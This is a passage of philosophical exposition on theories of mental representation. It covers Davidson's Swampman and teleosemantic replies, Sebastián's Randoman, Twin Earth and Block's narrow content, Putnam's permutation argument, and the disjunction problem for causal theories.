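Davidson denied that Swampman had thoughts because Swampman had had no contact with things, not because he lacked ancestors. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) compares this with her own similar story from 1984, in which she denied thoughts to an accidental double mainly because its evolutionary history was wrong. The two reasons can lead to different verdicts. A human brain that grew up in a vat would have normal ancestors but no contact with houses or friends. Someone who grew from accidentally assembled DNA and had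 an ordinary childhood would have plenty of contact but the wrong ancestry.

### The argument against history

Davidson told the story to support the view that thoughts depend on history, but critics of teleosemantics use it to argue the opposite. Their argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Swampman shares all of Davidson's present internal states and dispositions.
2. Davidson's states have contents.
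3. If two beings share all their present internal states and dispositions, and one has states with contents, then the other's states have at least some of the same contents.
4. Swampman has no history of selection or learning.
5. So a state can have content without any history of selection or learning.

The third premise is fairly modest because it says "at least some". Papineau, who rejects the argument, imagines a swamp duplicate of himself and accepts that it may be unable to think about his wife Rose or Nelson's Column. But he admits it would seem odd to deny that the duplicate can represent the wetness of the water it is standing in, or the attractions of the dry bank. If it climbs out, the obvious explanation is that it noticed the water and wanted to be dry.

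Nobody in this debate denies that Davidson's states have contents, and Swampman shares Davidson's internal states by stipulation. One could still object that no such duplicate is possible. Millikan considers this objection at the end of her paper, calling it comic relief. Biologists point out that nobody can make a large molecule like haemoglobin by throwing its components together, because they only join through a long series of reactions in the right order. Physicists reply that the laws of nature work equally well in either direction of time, so one could in principle make a Swampman by reversing the motion of every particle in a decomposing body. But this Swampman would go on running backwards. His cells would get younger, his digestive system would produce fresh hamburgers, and he would remember what he was about to do. The joke doesn't show that every method of making Swampman would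 fail, and the argument needs only a possible duplicate.

### The comparison with water

Most teleosemanticists deny the third premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually intend their theories to state the real nature of mental states, and they think people can recognise such states without being experts on their nature. Ordinary people recognise water by its look, its taste and where they find it, but chemists had to discover that it is H₂O. Hilary Putnam imagined a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. The possibility of such a liquid doesn't refute the claim that water is H₂O, because the liquid would not be water.

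Millikan, Neander and Papineau treat Swampman the same way. He has all the features people use to recognise a thinker, but every real thinker studied so far also has a history of selection. If that history is the real nature of representation, then Swampman only appears to represent things, as XYZ only appears to be water.

The comparison with water depends on Swampman being imaginary. If Earth's rivers had contained a mixture of H₂O and XYZ, chemists could not have concluded that water is H₂O. Papineau accepted in 2001 that actual creatures like Swampman would be "a real threat" to teleosemantics, though he thought scientists could set aside a few odd cases if doing so simplified their theory.

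Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been many such creatures. Every type of representation must have started with some individual. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a new inner state, which occurs when a snake is near and makes the animal flee. The animal lives longer and passes the state on to its offspring. In the offspring, the state has a very short selection history, so it can represent snakes. The parent's state has the same causes and effects, but on a strictly historical theory it represents nothing.

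Peters is right that teleosemanticists can't dismiss these animals as fiction. But they can accept the consequence more easily here than with Swampman, since it isn't obvious that a single new link between a stimulus and a response represents anything. Peters also mentions Graham Macdonald's worry that if the first animal's state didn't represent snakes, selection can't have favoured the state for representing them. A teleosemanticist can answer that selection favoured fleeing when a snake was near, and that the state came to represent snakes as a result.

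### Schulte's objection

Even if every actual thinker has a history of selection, thinking may not consist in having that history. Peter Schulte raised this objection to Papineau in 2020. People discovered by investigation that water is the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but that is not the nature of water. Being composed of H₂O is a better candidate because it explains the features by which people recognise water, such as being liquid at ordinary temperatures.

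A history of selection does not seem to explain the corresponding features of thinkers. People recognise a belief by what causes it now and what it leads someone to do. When Davidson reaches for a glass, the present state of his brain explains the movement. Swampman's brain is in the same state, which explains the same movement, although Swampman has no history of selection. So selection looks more like the fact about the Earth's surface than like H₂O.

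To help teleosemanticists answer the Swampman objection, Schulte suggested that the everyday idea of a belief also includes a standard, which true beliefs meet and false ones don't, and that selection explains this standard. Papineau rejects this reply because success semantics also distinguishes true beliefs from false ones, without appealing to history. Teleosemanticists could instead say that evolution designed people to believe what is true, which history does explain, but critics who credit Swampman with beliefs don't accept that design is part of the everyday idea.

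Papineau's own answer, from 2022, is that Schulte is wrong about what the nature of a kind has to explain. A natural kind is a group whose members share many features. For example, all samples of water have the same density, boiling point and electrical conductivity. None of these features causes the others, so their always occurring together would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something else were responsible for all of them. Water's composition is responsible, and Papineau thinks this is why it counts as water's essence. In his view, an essence has to explain why the features occur together across the whole kind, but it need not produce them in each member.

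Some kinds have historical essences. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies evolved separately, but they all have sharp senses and large mouths or beaks, and can swoop, because each lineage faced similar pressures to catch insects in flight. Papineau concludes that the essence of being an "aerial insectivore" is having evolved under such pressures, and that nothing without this history can be one.

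He thinks that representation is a kind of this sort. Eyes evolved independently dozens of times, and other senses also evolved more than once. The resulting systems still have a lot in common:

- They have a producer and a consumer.
- There are different states for a range of related circumstances, as when the frog's cells signal prey in different directions.
- The system can recognise the same thing under different conditions. A monkey can identify a leopard from several angles, or when a branch hides part of it.
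- The system builds up complex representations from simpler ones, such as those of edges and distances.
- Conditioning adjusts which stimuli produce a state and which responses follow from it.

An animal with one of these features usually has the others, because selection favoured animals that could fit their behaviour to their circumstances. Papineau therefore holds that to represent a condition is to have a state that selection shaped to fit behaviour to that condition. Swampman has no history of selection, so on this view he definitely does not represent anything.

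Papineau seems right that history can determine what kind a thing belongs to. It is less clear that we should classify representations by their history when we use them to explain behaviour. Suppose lightning produced a perfect duplicate of a swallow, which then spent the summer catching flies over a pond. On Papineau's view it would not be an aerial insectivore, but an ecologist who wanted to know what was eating the flies would have to count it. Similarly, someone who wants to predict whether Swampman will climb out of the water needs to know how his states work, but not where they came from.

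In 2001 Papineau defended a weaker version of the reply, allowing that the word "belief" might apply to swamp people in a possible world that contained many of them. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson replied that this made his view hardly different from functionalism about belief. Papineau now avoids this objection by taking "belief" to name a historical kind, which Swampman doesn't belong to in any possible world. This makes his view clearer, but it also makes the view depend on the argument about natural kinds.

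### A dispute about words

If both sides agree about how Swampman works and where he came from, they may disagree only about how to use the word "represent". Millikan takes this possibility seriously and illustrates it with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps its belly toward him. He has been north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never behind it, so whether he has gone round it depends on what "go round" means. The two senses usually coincide, and people have to choose between them when they don't. Representation could be similar, because ancestry, learning and present abilities normally occur together, but Swampman has only the abilities.

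Millikan thinks the dispute is more than verbal, because psychology has to study a real kind. By this she means a group in which there is a reason why examining a few members teaches us about most of them. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog, because frogs inherit their genes from a common stock and selection removes most harmful mutations. Swampman and Davidson form another real kind, since they share their inner structure. But no real kind includes both Swampman and the rest of humanity, so she thinks human psychology doesn't apply to him.

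One objection is that facts about people let us predict a lot about Swampman. Humans generally salivate, so Davidson probably does, and therefore Swampman does too. Millikan accepts this inference but says that it connects humans to Swampman only by logic, not by anything in nature. She adds that there is no separate science of swamp people either, because one could imagine changing a swamp person molecule by molecule into an elephant or the Eiffel Tower, with no natural place to stop.

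Her argument is good evidence that nobody could have discovered psychology by studying accidental beings. If a swamp held a thousand random objects, we could examine one and learn nothing about the next. But what psychologists have already discovered may still apply to an accidental being known to duplicate a human. If thirst makes Davidson drink because of how his brain is arranged, it will make Swampman drink for the same reason.

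### Randoman

Sebastián (2016), in *Functions and mental representation*, describes a variant of Swampman that is closer to real science. A computer generates a random string of zeros and ones and translates each pair of digits into one of the four letters of DNA. A machine then builds the corresponding molecules, and scientists put them into a cell that can grow into an organism. Almost every attempt fails, but eventually one produces a baby who is just like a human. Sebastián calls him Randoman.

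Randoman is not a copy of anyone. If scientists had copied Davidson's DNA, the resulting person would inherit the functions that selection gave to Davidson's brain. Sebastián compares this to a machine that paints a second *Guernica* from a list of Picasso's brushstrokes. A machine that followed random lists might eventually paint *Guernica* too, but its horse's head would not be a copy of Picasso's. The cell that Randoman grew from has ancestors, but selection did not favour such cells for representing anything.

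Randoman goes to school, learns to talk and gets a doctorate. One day he goes into a shop to buy what look like strawberries. They turn out to be raspberries, so he buys peaches instead. He explains that he wanted strawberries and mistook the raspberries for them. On a theory that makes content depend on natural selection, at least some of the states he mentions have no content, so his explanation is false.

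Sebastián argues that this leaves such a theory with a dilemma. If scientists can fully explain what Randoman did without mentioning content, they can explain Davidson's shopping without it too, and there is little point in a theory of content. If they need content to explain what Randoman did, then content doesn't require natural selection.

A teleosemanticist could reply, by analogy with XYZ, that Randoman's states have some other property that resembles representation, which Sebastián calls representation\*. But everyone who has representation also has representation\*, since it consists of whatever Randoman shares with ordinary people. If representation\* is enough to explain why Randoman went into the shop, it also explains why Davidson would. The comparison with water fails here because ordinary water contains no XYZ that could provide the explanation instead.

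Randoman is not a counterexample to all history-based theories, however. He has a childhood, so he has learned what strawberries look like and what people call them. Davidson's reason for denying thoughts to Swampman therefore doesn't apply to him, and a theory on which learning is enough for content wouldn't deny him thoughts either. Sebastián limits his target to theories that require natural selection, though he doubts that learning can account for every kind of content, since learning may depend on unlearned perceptual states.

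### Extending the case of Davidson's mother

Most philosophers agree that Swampman has no concept of Davidson's mother, because he has never had contact with her. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder (2010) defends history-based theories by arguing that, for the same reason, Swampman lacks the other concepts he seems to have.

Ryder compares the brain to a machine that makes scale models. Someone puts a hat into the machine, which takes a mould, shrinks it and produces a small plastic hat. The model represents that particular hat because the hat was its template. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that happens to look like Elvis, the blob doesn't represent Elvis. On Ryder's theory of the cerebral cortex, regularities in the environment shape the connections between brain cells in a similar way, and each group of cells represents whatever served as its template. This is true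 of the cells for *red* as well as those for *Mom*. Swampman's cells had no templates, so on this theory they represent nothing.

Ryder softens this verdict. Swampman's brain still matches Davidson's house, just as a rock a hiker picks up might happen to share its shape. This match explains why Swampman can find the kitchen. For convenience, we can assign his states the contents that make best sense of what he does. Ryder even allows that Swampman has beliefs and desires, because he takes these to be causal roles that a state can occupy without being true or false of anything.

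Ryder also imagines a Swampwoman who looks like Millikan but whose brain matches the world badly, so she behaves rather strangely. He thinks few people would credit her with a large number of false beliefs. They would say her states aren't about anything in particular. But if someone scrambled Millikan's own brain into the same condition, they would be more inclined to say she had false beliefs about her family and her cats. This is a good argument that history matters to content, since the two brains are alike and only their pasts differ. But it works best for beliefs about particular individuals, which the critic's third premise already allows Swampman to lack.

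Ryder acknowledges that the step from Davidson's mother to *red* depends heavily on his theory of the brain. Without that theory, the two cases differ in an important way. Swampman can already tell red things from green ones and use the difference to choose ripe tomatoes, but nothing he can do would distinguish Davidson's mother from an identical twin.

### Acquiring content later

The fourth premise, that Swampman has no history of selection or learning, is strictly true only at the moment he appears. Shea holds that Swampman's states have no content at first but acquire it as he interacts with things and learns from the results. On his theory, an individual's own recent past can give functions to its states, as it does for the tumbling bacterium. If drinking keeps Swampman alive, getting water can become a function of the states that led him to drink.

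Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, had already defended a similar view, on which the change happens very quickly. Suppose Davidson was about to swat a fly when lightning struck. Swampman starts to move his hand in the same way. He soon stops if there is no fly near him, but if there is one, he follows it with his eyes and keeps swatting. Feedback from the fly is now part of why the states controlling his hand persist, and Lalor thinks this is enough to make them about the fly. Swampman gets other contents one at a time. His states can come to be about beech trees, for example, when he asks a passer-by where to find one and acts on the answer.

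Neander denied that Swampman could acquire content like this. On her view, learning needs basic perceptual states that selection has already given a function, so Swampman can only behave as if he were learning. Lalor thinks this favours evolution for no good reason. If feedback from a tree keeps certain cells responding to its edges, the feedback explains why they continue to do so, just as selection explains why such cells persist over many generations.

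This view may explain why people find it so hard to deny that Swampman has thoughts. They picture him talking to friends and writing articles, which would take him days or weeks, and by then he could have plenty of content. But his skills don't improve in the meantime. He could swat flies and find the kitchen from the start, so a critic can say that gaining content makes no difference to what he can do. Shea could reply that content explains success, and that Swampman's first successes were accidents. He did get his abilities by accident, but it seems to be no accident that he ends up dry when he first climbs out of the water.

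### What role theories gain

A role theorist can say that Swampman has thoughts as soon as he appears. His thirst leads him to drink, and water would quench it, so on Whyte's theory it is already a desire for water. He makes the same inferences with "and" as Davidson, so he already has that concept. Lewis's theory also gives role a part, but it doesn't yield this result so easily. Lewis interprets people partly in light of their past evidence, which Swampman lacks, and partly by comparing them with others of their kind. If Millikan is right, Swampman's kind includes no one besides Davidson and himself.

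Thoughts about particular people are more difficult. When Swampman sees Davidson's wife, he has the same internal state Davidson would have had, but he would also have it if he saw her identical twin. Davidson's thoughts are about his wife rather than the twin because she is the one he met and married. Swampman's short-armed role can't distinguish the two women. Block's separate theory of reference might, but if it relies on past contact, it gives the same answer as Davidson. Harman allows roles to include relations to past things, which would make this part of his theory historical too.

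A long-armed theorist might appeal only to present relations and say that Swampman's thoughts are about whatever he is disposed to respond to in his surroundings. Millikan argues that no such dispositions can fix what his thoughts are about. His actual encounters are not enough, because he may never come across some things he thinks about, such as molybdenum. He may also see Elise, the sister of the original man's wife, in the garden, mistake her for the wife, and never find out.

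So the theorist has to include what Swampman would do in other circumstances, and say which circumstances count. If the wife wore a good enough disguise, he wouldn't recognise her. If a woman in Australia who looks just like her moved to Berkeley, he would greet the wrong woman. At Disneyland he might take mechanical rabbits for real ones. A theorist would naturally exclude such cases as abnormal, but Millikan asks what makes circumstances normal for Swampman. For a human being, they could be the circumstances in which human beings have lived, or in which this person learned to use the concept, but Swampman has no past of either sort.

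Millikan concludes that present dispositions place no limits on what Swampman is thinking about, which seems too strong. A vase is fragile even though wrapping it in a blanket would keep it from breaking, and nobody can list which circumstances count when we call it fragile. Swampman's disposition to respond to water could be vague in the same way and still rule out sand. But vagueness doesn't explain how he could think about the wife rather than her twin, since he would respond to both women identically in every circumstance.

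The role theorist can accept that Swampman has only a general thought at first, such as one of a woman with a certain face who lives in a certain house. If Davidson's wife is the only such woman, the thought fits her, but by luck. Once Swampman has met her, he can think about her in particular. This position is sensible, but it makes thoughts about individuals depend on past contact with them. It therefore supports Davidson's requirement for these thoughts, but not Millikan's requirement of natural selection.

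The two kinds of theory also differ on Swampman's apparent memories. He seems to remember a childhood and a wedding. If functional role gives him the belief that he once got married, that belief is false, and so are thousands of others about his past. On a theory that requires selection or contact, he has no false beliefs when he steps out of the swamp, because he has no beliefs with content.

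## Duplicates in different surroundings: Twin Earth

The best-known hard case for role theories is a pair of duplicates whose surroundings differ. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. He set the story in 1750, when nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth. Both call the liquid in their lakes "water" and drink it when they are thirsty.

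Putnam concluded that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his twin's to XYZ. When Oscar teaches a child the word by pointing at a glass, he means it to apply to anything that is the same liquid as the one in the glass, and scientists may take a long time to discover what counts as the same liquid. If a traveller had brought Oscar a bottle of XYZ, he would have called it water and been wrong, while his twin would have called it water and been right. The two words have the same short-armed role, so that role determines neither what a word refers to nor when a belief is true. Current-cause and history-based theories can explain the difference, because different liquids caused the two men's thoughts and quenched their thirst.

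Since the human body is mostly water, Oscar and his twin can't be exact duplicates. Block's version avoids this problem. In it, a teenager on each planet thinks "Michael Jackson struts". The planets are made of the same materials, but they contain two different singers. If the singer on Twin Earth can't strut and a stuntman does it for him, the teenager there has a false belief and her duplicate on Earth has a true one.

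In 1979 Tyler Burge described a case in which what a man believes depends on his community. A man who has had arthritis in his wrists for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts this. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. In that community his belief is true, and it isn't about arthritis, because nobody around him has that concept.

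The man treats the doctor's answer as news about his thigh, which suggests that he was wrong about his illness as well as about an English word. This counts against the reply that he has a private concept that covers his thigh and has only misused the word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a role theorist can accept Burge's verdict if the relevant inferential role belongs to the community, so that the man's concept depends on the inferences that doctors make. That view is natural for Brandom, but not for anyone who wants to find a state's content by examining one person.

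### Narrow content and a separate theory of reference

Block, Colin McGinn and Brian Loar respond to Twin Earth by splitting content into two parts. Short-armed functional role determines narrow content, which all internal duplicates share, and a separate theory of reference accounts for wide content, which can differ between them.

Block's argument for narrow content starts from how duplicates behave. Suppose a man's trousers catch fire beside a swimming pool. He thinks that water puts out fires, and jumps in. On Twin Earth, his duplicate has the matching thought and jumps into a pool of XYZ. Block thinks the two jumps have a common explanation, which we would miss if we said only that one man was thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

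The word "I" provides a model for what the men share. Two people who each believe "I am about to be run over" will both leap aside, although their beliefs concern different people. They share a rule, which is that "I" refers to whoever is using it. Similarly, Block takes the narrow content of "water" to determine a function *f* from a thinker's surroundings to what the word refers to:

*f*(Earth) = H₂O and *f*(Twin Earth) = XYZ.

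If Oscar had grown up on Twin Earth, his word "water" would have referred to XYZ. Narrow content can also differ when wide content is the same. If Block had forgotten who he was, he could believe "Ned Block is about to be run over" without believing "I am about to be run over", and so stay where he was.

Block also imagines a tour bus with passengers from both planets. Those from Earth would rather drink water than petrol, while the others have preferences about XYZ but none about water. Psychologists usually attribute such differences to people's genes and to what has stimulated their senses, but these passengers are alike in both respects. If their preferences really differ, Block says, the cause leaves no trace in anybody's body, which would be a kind of action at a distance.

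That conclusion seems too strong. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies abroad, without any change in her body, and nobody suspects action at a distance. But until she hears of his death, being a widow explains nothing she does. This supports Block's more modest claim that psychologists need some way of classifying beliefs that ignores such differences.

The main drawback of the view is that narrow content is neither true nor false until we add the thinker's surroundings. If a belief's content is the condition under which it is true, narrow content isn't really content. Fodor once accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the assumption that if we take away meaning's relation to the world, what remains is still a kind of meaning. Block agrees that there is such a fallacy, since taking colour away from redness doesn't leave colourless redness. But he claims only that narrow content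 helps to determine meaning. He compares it to the movement of a fist in a punch, which is part of hitting someone even though a fist can move in the same way without hitting anyone. He thinks that whether to call narrow content "semantic" is a question about words.

Block is right that the label hardly matters, but only a state with a truth condition can misrepresent. So the theory of reference has to explain misrepresentation, and Block leaves open which theory to use. A role theorist who adopts Fodor's theory faces the objections to current-cause theories, and one who appeals to past contact must accept part of what Davidson said about Swampman. Rapaport thinks the internal factor is enough to explain how someone understands language, because nobody can step outside her own mind to compare her words with their referents. That may be correct about understanding, but it doesn't settle whether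 Oscar was right about the bottle.

Block thinks that role is still the more basic factor, because it determines which theory of reference is true. Saul Kripke imagined that Moses did nothing the Bible says he did, but was an Egyptian fig merchant who spread stories about himself. Most people would then say that Moses didn't do those things, not that he never existed. The way they use the name makes it refer to the man it came from, whatever he did. On Block's view, a causal theory is right for names because people reason with names in this way.

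In 1992 Fodor and Lepore asked what holds the two factors together. Block reports them as asking why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Someone would accept such a sentence after looking at a greenish pond, and might infer that the pond was full of algae, but the sentence would be true whatever colour the pond was.

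Block replies that nothing in his approach restricts which roles can go with which truth conditions, and that anyone who believes in both can ask the same question. But his opponents can answer it more easily. A current-cause theorist can say that the sentence means that 3 is prime, and that its owner reasons very strangely about arithmetic. If role and truth condition are both parts of meaning, it is unclear what the sentence means when the two match so poorly.

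Block's own account of narrow content suggests a better reply. If the role of "water" determines a function from surroundings to referents, the role limits what the word can refer to. The word may refer to H₂O in one place and XYZ in another, but not to a number in any place where people learn it from ponds and taps. However, this reply implies that Block's theory restricts which roles can go with which truth conditions, which contradicts his answer to Fodor and Lepore.

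### Long arms, indexicals and denial

Gilbert Harman can distinguish Oscar from his twin without adding a second factor to functional role. Harman's long-armed roles include the things a person perceives and acts on, so the role of "water" involves H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

Block asks what Harman should say about an astronaut from Earth who lands in a lake on Twin Earth and radios home, "Surrounded by water." Harman agrees with Putnam that the message is false, even though the liquid the astronaut is now perceiving and swimming in is XYZ. Harman therefore appeals to the word's normal context, so that its role involves the liquid the astronaut normally refers to. He also extends the roles of "elm" and "beech" into the minds of experts, because many people who can't tell the two trees apart still refer to elms when they say "elm". Both extensions seem reasonable, but the first makes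 the word's role depend on the past. The astronaut's normal liquid is H₂O only because he used to live on Earth, and if he stayed on Twin Earth for forty years, his normal liquid would presumably become XYZ.

Long-armed role also makes it harder to explain how people know what they are thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that Oscar would be ignorant of his own thoughts, since their content depends on a chemical composition he has never heard of, and that this could undermine his reasoning. Suppose that after forty years the astronaut's word "water" refers to XYZ, except when he is remembering his childhood. He recalls that water put out a fire at his school, sees water in a bucket, and concludes that the bucket contains the same liquid that put out the fire. His conclusion is false because "water" changes reference during the argument, and he could never discover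 this just by thinking. Other theories on which content depends on surroundings face the same difficulty, but the encyclopedia considers it especially severe for Harman's, because a concept's role in the wider world can differ from its role in the person's own thinking.

Paul Horwich prefers to say that "water" means the same on both planets. Roughly, it means "the colourless, odourless liquid in our lakes and rivers", where "our" picks out different lakes for different speakers. This explains well how a word could have a constant meaning and a varying reference, but it is less helpful as an account of thought. Two people who say "I am ill" use words with the same meaning, but one may be right and the other wrong, and a theory of representation has to explain what each of them believes. The encyclopedia therefore objects that constant meanings, like narrow content, are not really content.

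The remaining option is to deny that Oscar and his twin refer to different things. Perhaps both use "water" to mean *colourless, odourless liquid*, so that their beliefs are true of H₂O and XYZ alike. This view is supported by the fact that both men would behave in the same ways and explain the word in the same terms. It is also much simpler for the role theorist, who can say that short-armed role alone fixes truth conditions.

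Denial is tolerable for water in 1750 but less so for other cases. Someone who buys a gold ring wants it to be gold, and will feel cheated if a jeweller tells her it isn't, even if it passes every test she could have done herself. If "gold" meant whatever passes her own tests, she would have no complaint. Denial is least plausible for thoughts about people. Each teenager admires one particular singer, and it would be odd to say that both admire whoever looks and sounds a certain way. As with Davidson's wife and her twin, internal states do not seem to settle which individual a thought is about.

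### Reinterpreting the whole language

An older argument suggests that structure fails to fix reference even without a second planet like Twin Earth. Bertrand Russell held in the 1920s that we can learn from science only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, meaning the pattern in which things are related, and not what the things or the relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that if we don't know which relations make up the structure, we know little more than how many things the world contains. In logic, a relation is just a set of pairs, and we can choose any pairs we like, so any collection with the right number of members has relations on it that fit the required pattern.

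Putnam later used similar reasoning about language. Suppose that Rex is a dog, Tibbles is a cat and Squeak is a mouse. Rex chases Tibbles, Tibbles chases Squeak, and there is no other chasing. Now reinterpret the names so that "Rex" refers to Tibbles, "Tibbles" refers to Squeak and "Squeak" refers to Rex. To compensate, let "chases" stand for a new relation, chases\*, which holds between two animals if and only if chasing holds between the animals whose names they have taken. Then Tibbles chases\* Squeak, because Rex chases Tibbles, and Squeak chases\* Rex, because Tibbles chases Squeak.

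| Sentence | What it says on the new interpretation | Truth value on both interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex chases Tibbles" | Tibbles chases\* Squeak | True |
| "Tibbles chases Squeak" | Squeak chases\* Rex | True |
| "Squeak chases Rex" | Rex chases\* Tibbles | False |
| "Something chases Squeak" | Something chases\* Rex | True |

The method works for any number of objects and relations. Let π be the swap, so that a name that used to refer to *a* now refers to π(*a*). Replace each relation R with a relation R\* such that

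R\*(π(*a*), π(*b*)) if and only if R(*a*, *b*).

Every simple sentence then keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with words like "not", "and" and "something". Every valid inference remains valid. Nobody could detect the swap by examining which sentences a person accepts or how she reasons with them.

Kuhn (2024), in *The Content of Inference*, discusses a version by Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget. It starts with the inference from "Socrates is human" and "humans are mortal" to "Socrates is mortal". If "Socrates" instead refers to Argos, the dog of Odysseus, and "human" stands for human\*, a property that belongs to Argos and to every human except Socrates, the inference is as good as before but is now about a dog. Kuhn argues that the same method can replace all the objects a person thinks about with any others, provided there are equally many. Inferential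 role would then determine only the meanings of logical words and the number of objects. Appealing to degrees of belief doesn't help, since they can stay the same while the objects change.

Kuhn adds that the swap also leaves truth conditions open, but whether it does depends on how we define the new relation. By the rule above, Tibbles chases\* Squeak in exactly the circumstances in which Rex chases Tibbles, so the sentence keeps its truth conditions even though its words have new referents. A theorist who cares only about the truth conditions of whole beliefs could accept this, though she would also have to accept that nothing makes a belief about Rex rather than Tibbles. Newman's method changes the truth conditions too. If we let the three names refer to three coins and let "chases" stand for two listed pairs of them, "Rex chases Tibbles" would be true whatever the animals did.

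*Inferentialism, Australian-Style* cites permutations of this kind as part of the reason attempts at a naturalistic account of content made so little progress for two decades. Kuhn instead blames the standard way of describing content, which assigns objects and sets of objects to words. He thinks inferential role so obviously matters to content that we should identify some contents with inferential roles. That would protect the role theory, but the theory would still have to explain how someone can think about her own dog.

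### What could rule out a swap

One proposal is to count only relations that make a causal difference. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, defend computational theories of consciousness against the charge that computation depends on an observer's interpretation. They argue that a system's computational organisation consists in how its states would respond to interventions. An observer may read the same sequence of voltages in a circuit as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as a list of share prices, but if someone changes the voltage at a transistor, the rest of the circuit responds in a definite way however anyone interprets the voltages.

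This is a good answer to the objection that any rock could have the inferential roles of a person, since a rock's states don't respond to interventions in the right way. It doesn't answer Putnam, because his swap changes only what the states in the person's head refer to, and leaves the states and their effects on one another as they were. Ma and Kanai even require that the organisation they are looking for stay the same when an observer relabels the system's variables, so that organisation can't by itself favour one set of referents over another.

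Causation is more useful if we apply the test to relations in the world. When Rex chases Tibbles, he affects her, and if someone holds him back she stops running. Squeak chases\* Rex without affecting him. So if "chases" must stand for a relation in which one thing affects another, it can't stand for chases\*. This requirement rules out many interpretations, but not all the wrong ones. People also think about relations that aren't causal, such as being older than someone, and different things can stand in the same causal pattern. One domino knocks over a second, which knocks over a third, much as Rex sets Tibbles running and Tibbles sets Squeak running.

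David Lewis answered that some properties and relations are more natural than others. Things that are made of gold, or that have the same mass, resemble one another in a way that the members of an arbitrary list don't. According to Lewis, the correct interpretation of a person best combines fitting what they say and do with assigning natural referents. Chasing is a fairly natural relation and chases\* is not, so "chases" means chasing. The same preference explains why someone who bets on rain isn't betting that it will either rain or be snowing after the year 3000.

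Putnam thought that such answers only add more sentences to be reinterpreted. If we say that "chases" refers to a natural relation, he can reinterpret "natural" and "refers" too. Lewis replied that he was requiring the referents themselves to be natural, not adding a theory about naturalness to the person's beliefs and requiring it to come out true. This seems right. Similarly, a rule that dogs must be on leads applies to actual dogs and leads, and an owner can't comply by reinterpreting the sign.

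Lewis's appeal to naturalness also can't explain why Oscar's thoughts are about H₂O and his twin's are about XYZ, since the two substances are equally natural, or why the two teenagers are thinking of different singers. And because naturalness isn't a fact about anyone's inferences or behaviour, a role theorist who accepts Lewis's proposal has to admit that what a state represents depends partly on which similarities there are in the world, whether or not the thinker responds to them.

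The third proposal is that perception and action anchor the structure. A person's inner symbol for Rex becomes active when she sees him, and it leads her to throw a ball for him or call him in from the garden, so it can't refer to the cat. Kuhn objects that the anchors, not the structure, then determine reference. He says we can still swap the referents of every symbol without an anchor.

The three animals show that this isn't always true. Suppose only "Rex" has an anchor. We can still let "Tibbles" refer to the mouse and "Squeak" to the cat, and reinterpret "chases" so that each sentence keeps its truth value. But suppose instead that only "chases" is anchored, because the person can see when one animal is chasing another. Then only one way of assigning the three names to the three animals gives each sentence its original truth value. "Rex" must refer to the animal that chases and isn't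 chased, "Tibbles" to the one that does both, and "Squeak" to the one that is only chased. The names have no anchors, so their roles help determine what they refer to.

The result depends on the pattern of chasing. If Squeak also chased Rex, the chase would form a ring, and we could move every name one place around the ring without changing any truth values. In a world with many dogs, cats and mice, some of the names would need anchors too. But role can extend reference from a few anchored symbols to many others, much as links to older terms helped separate "force" from "mass". *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* associates the recent revival of work on content with "two-tiered" theories, in which one account covers a basic set of contents and role helps supply more complex ones.

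An anchor has to connect a symbol to the dog itself, because a connection to a pattern of light on the retina is compatible with many different causes of that pattern, including duplicate dogs on Twin Earth. So the role theorist must either adopt long-armed roles or combine short-armed ones with a theory of reference, the same two options she had in response to Twin Earth. She also has to say which of an anchor's causes matter, since a fox that crosses the garden at dusk may activate the symbol for Rex too. And it is far from obvious what would count as an anchor for a system trained only on text.

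## How each theory explains error

When a fox activates someone's symbol for her dog Rex, she has made a mistake only if the symbol doesn't also stand for foxes. A theory of content has to explain why it doesn't and account for other kinds of error.

Someone misapplies a concept when she mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night. She infers badly when she adds 68 and 57 and gets 115 because she forgot to carry the one. A malfunction occurs when part of her stops doing its job. After a stroke, for example, the state that used to send her to the tap when she was thirsty may no longer affect what she does. She may not be wrong about anything, but a theory still has to explain whether the damaged state keeps its old content.

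### The disjunction problem

Mistaken judgements have causes, just as correct ones do. When someone mistakes a cow for a horse, the cow causes the thought *horse*. If that thought means whatever causes it, then it means *horse or cow*, and the person was right. This is the same disjunction problem as in the water and vodka example.

Current-cause theories face this problem first because they start from everything that causes a state. Some of those causes have nothing to do with what the state is about. A dose of LSD or a brain tumour might make someone think of a dog, and so might the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Thinking of a dog on hearing the question isn't a mistake, but the thought isn't about the question. The theorist therefore needs a way to separate the causes that determine content from all other causes,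 including those that don't produce errors.

Dennis Stampe suggested counting only what causes a state in normal conditions. In daylight, at close range and with a clear head, people don't mistake cows for horses. But the question about Fido and the pattern of light that a horse casts on the retina also cause thoughts in normal conditions. Fodor added in 1984 that even if only horses cause the thought in good light, it might mean *horse in good light*, or *horse* by day and *horse or cow* by night. People's thoughts don't change their meaning at dusk, but a theorist who ties content to causes has to explain why not.

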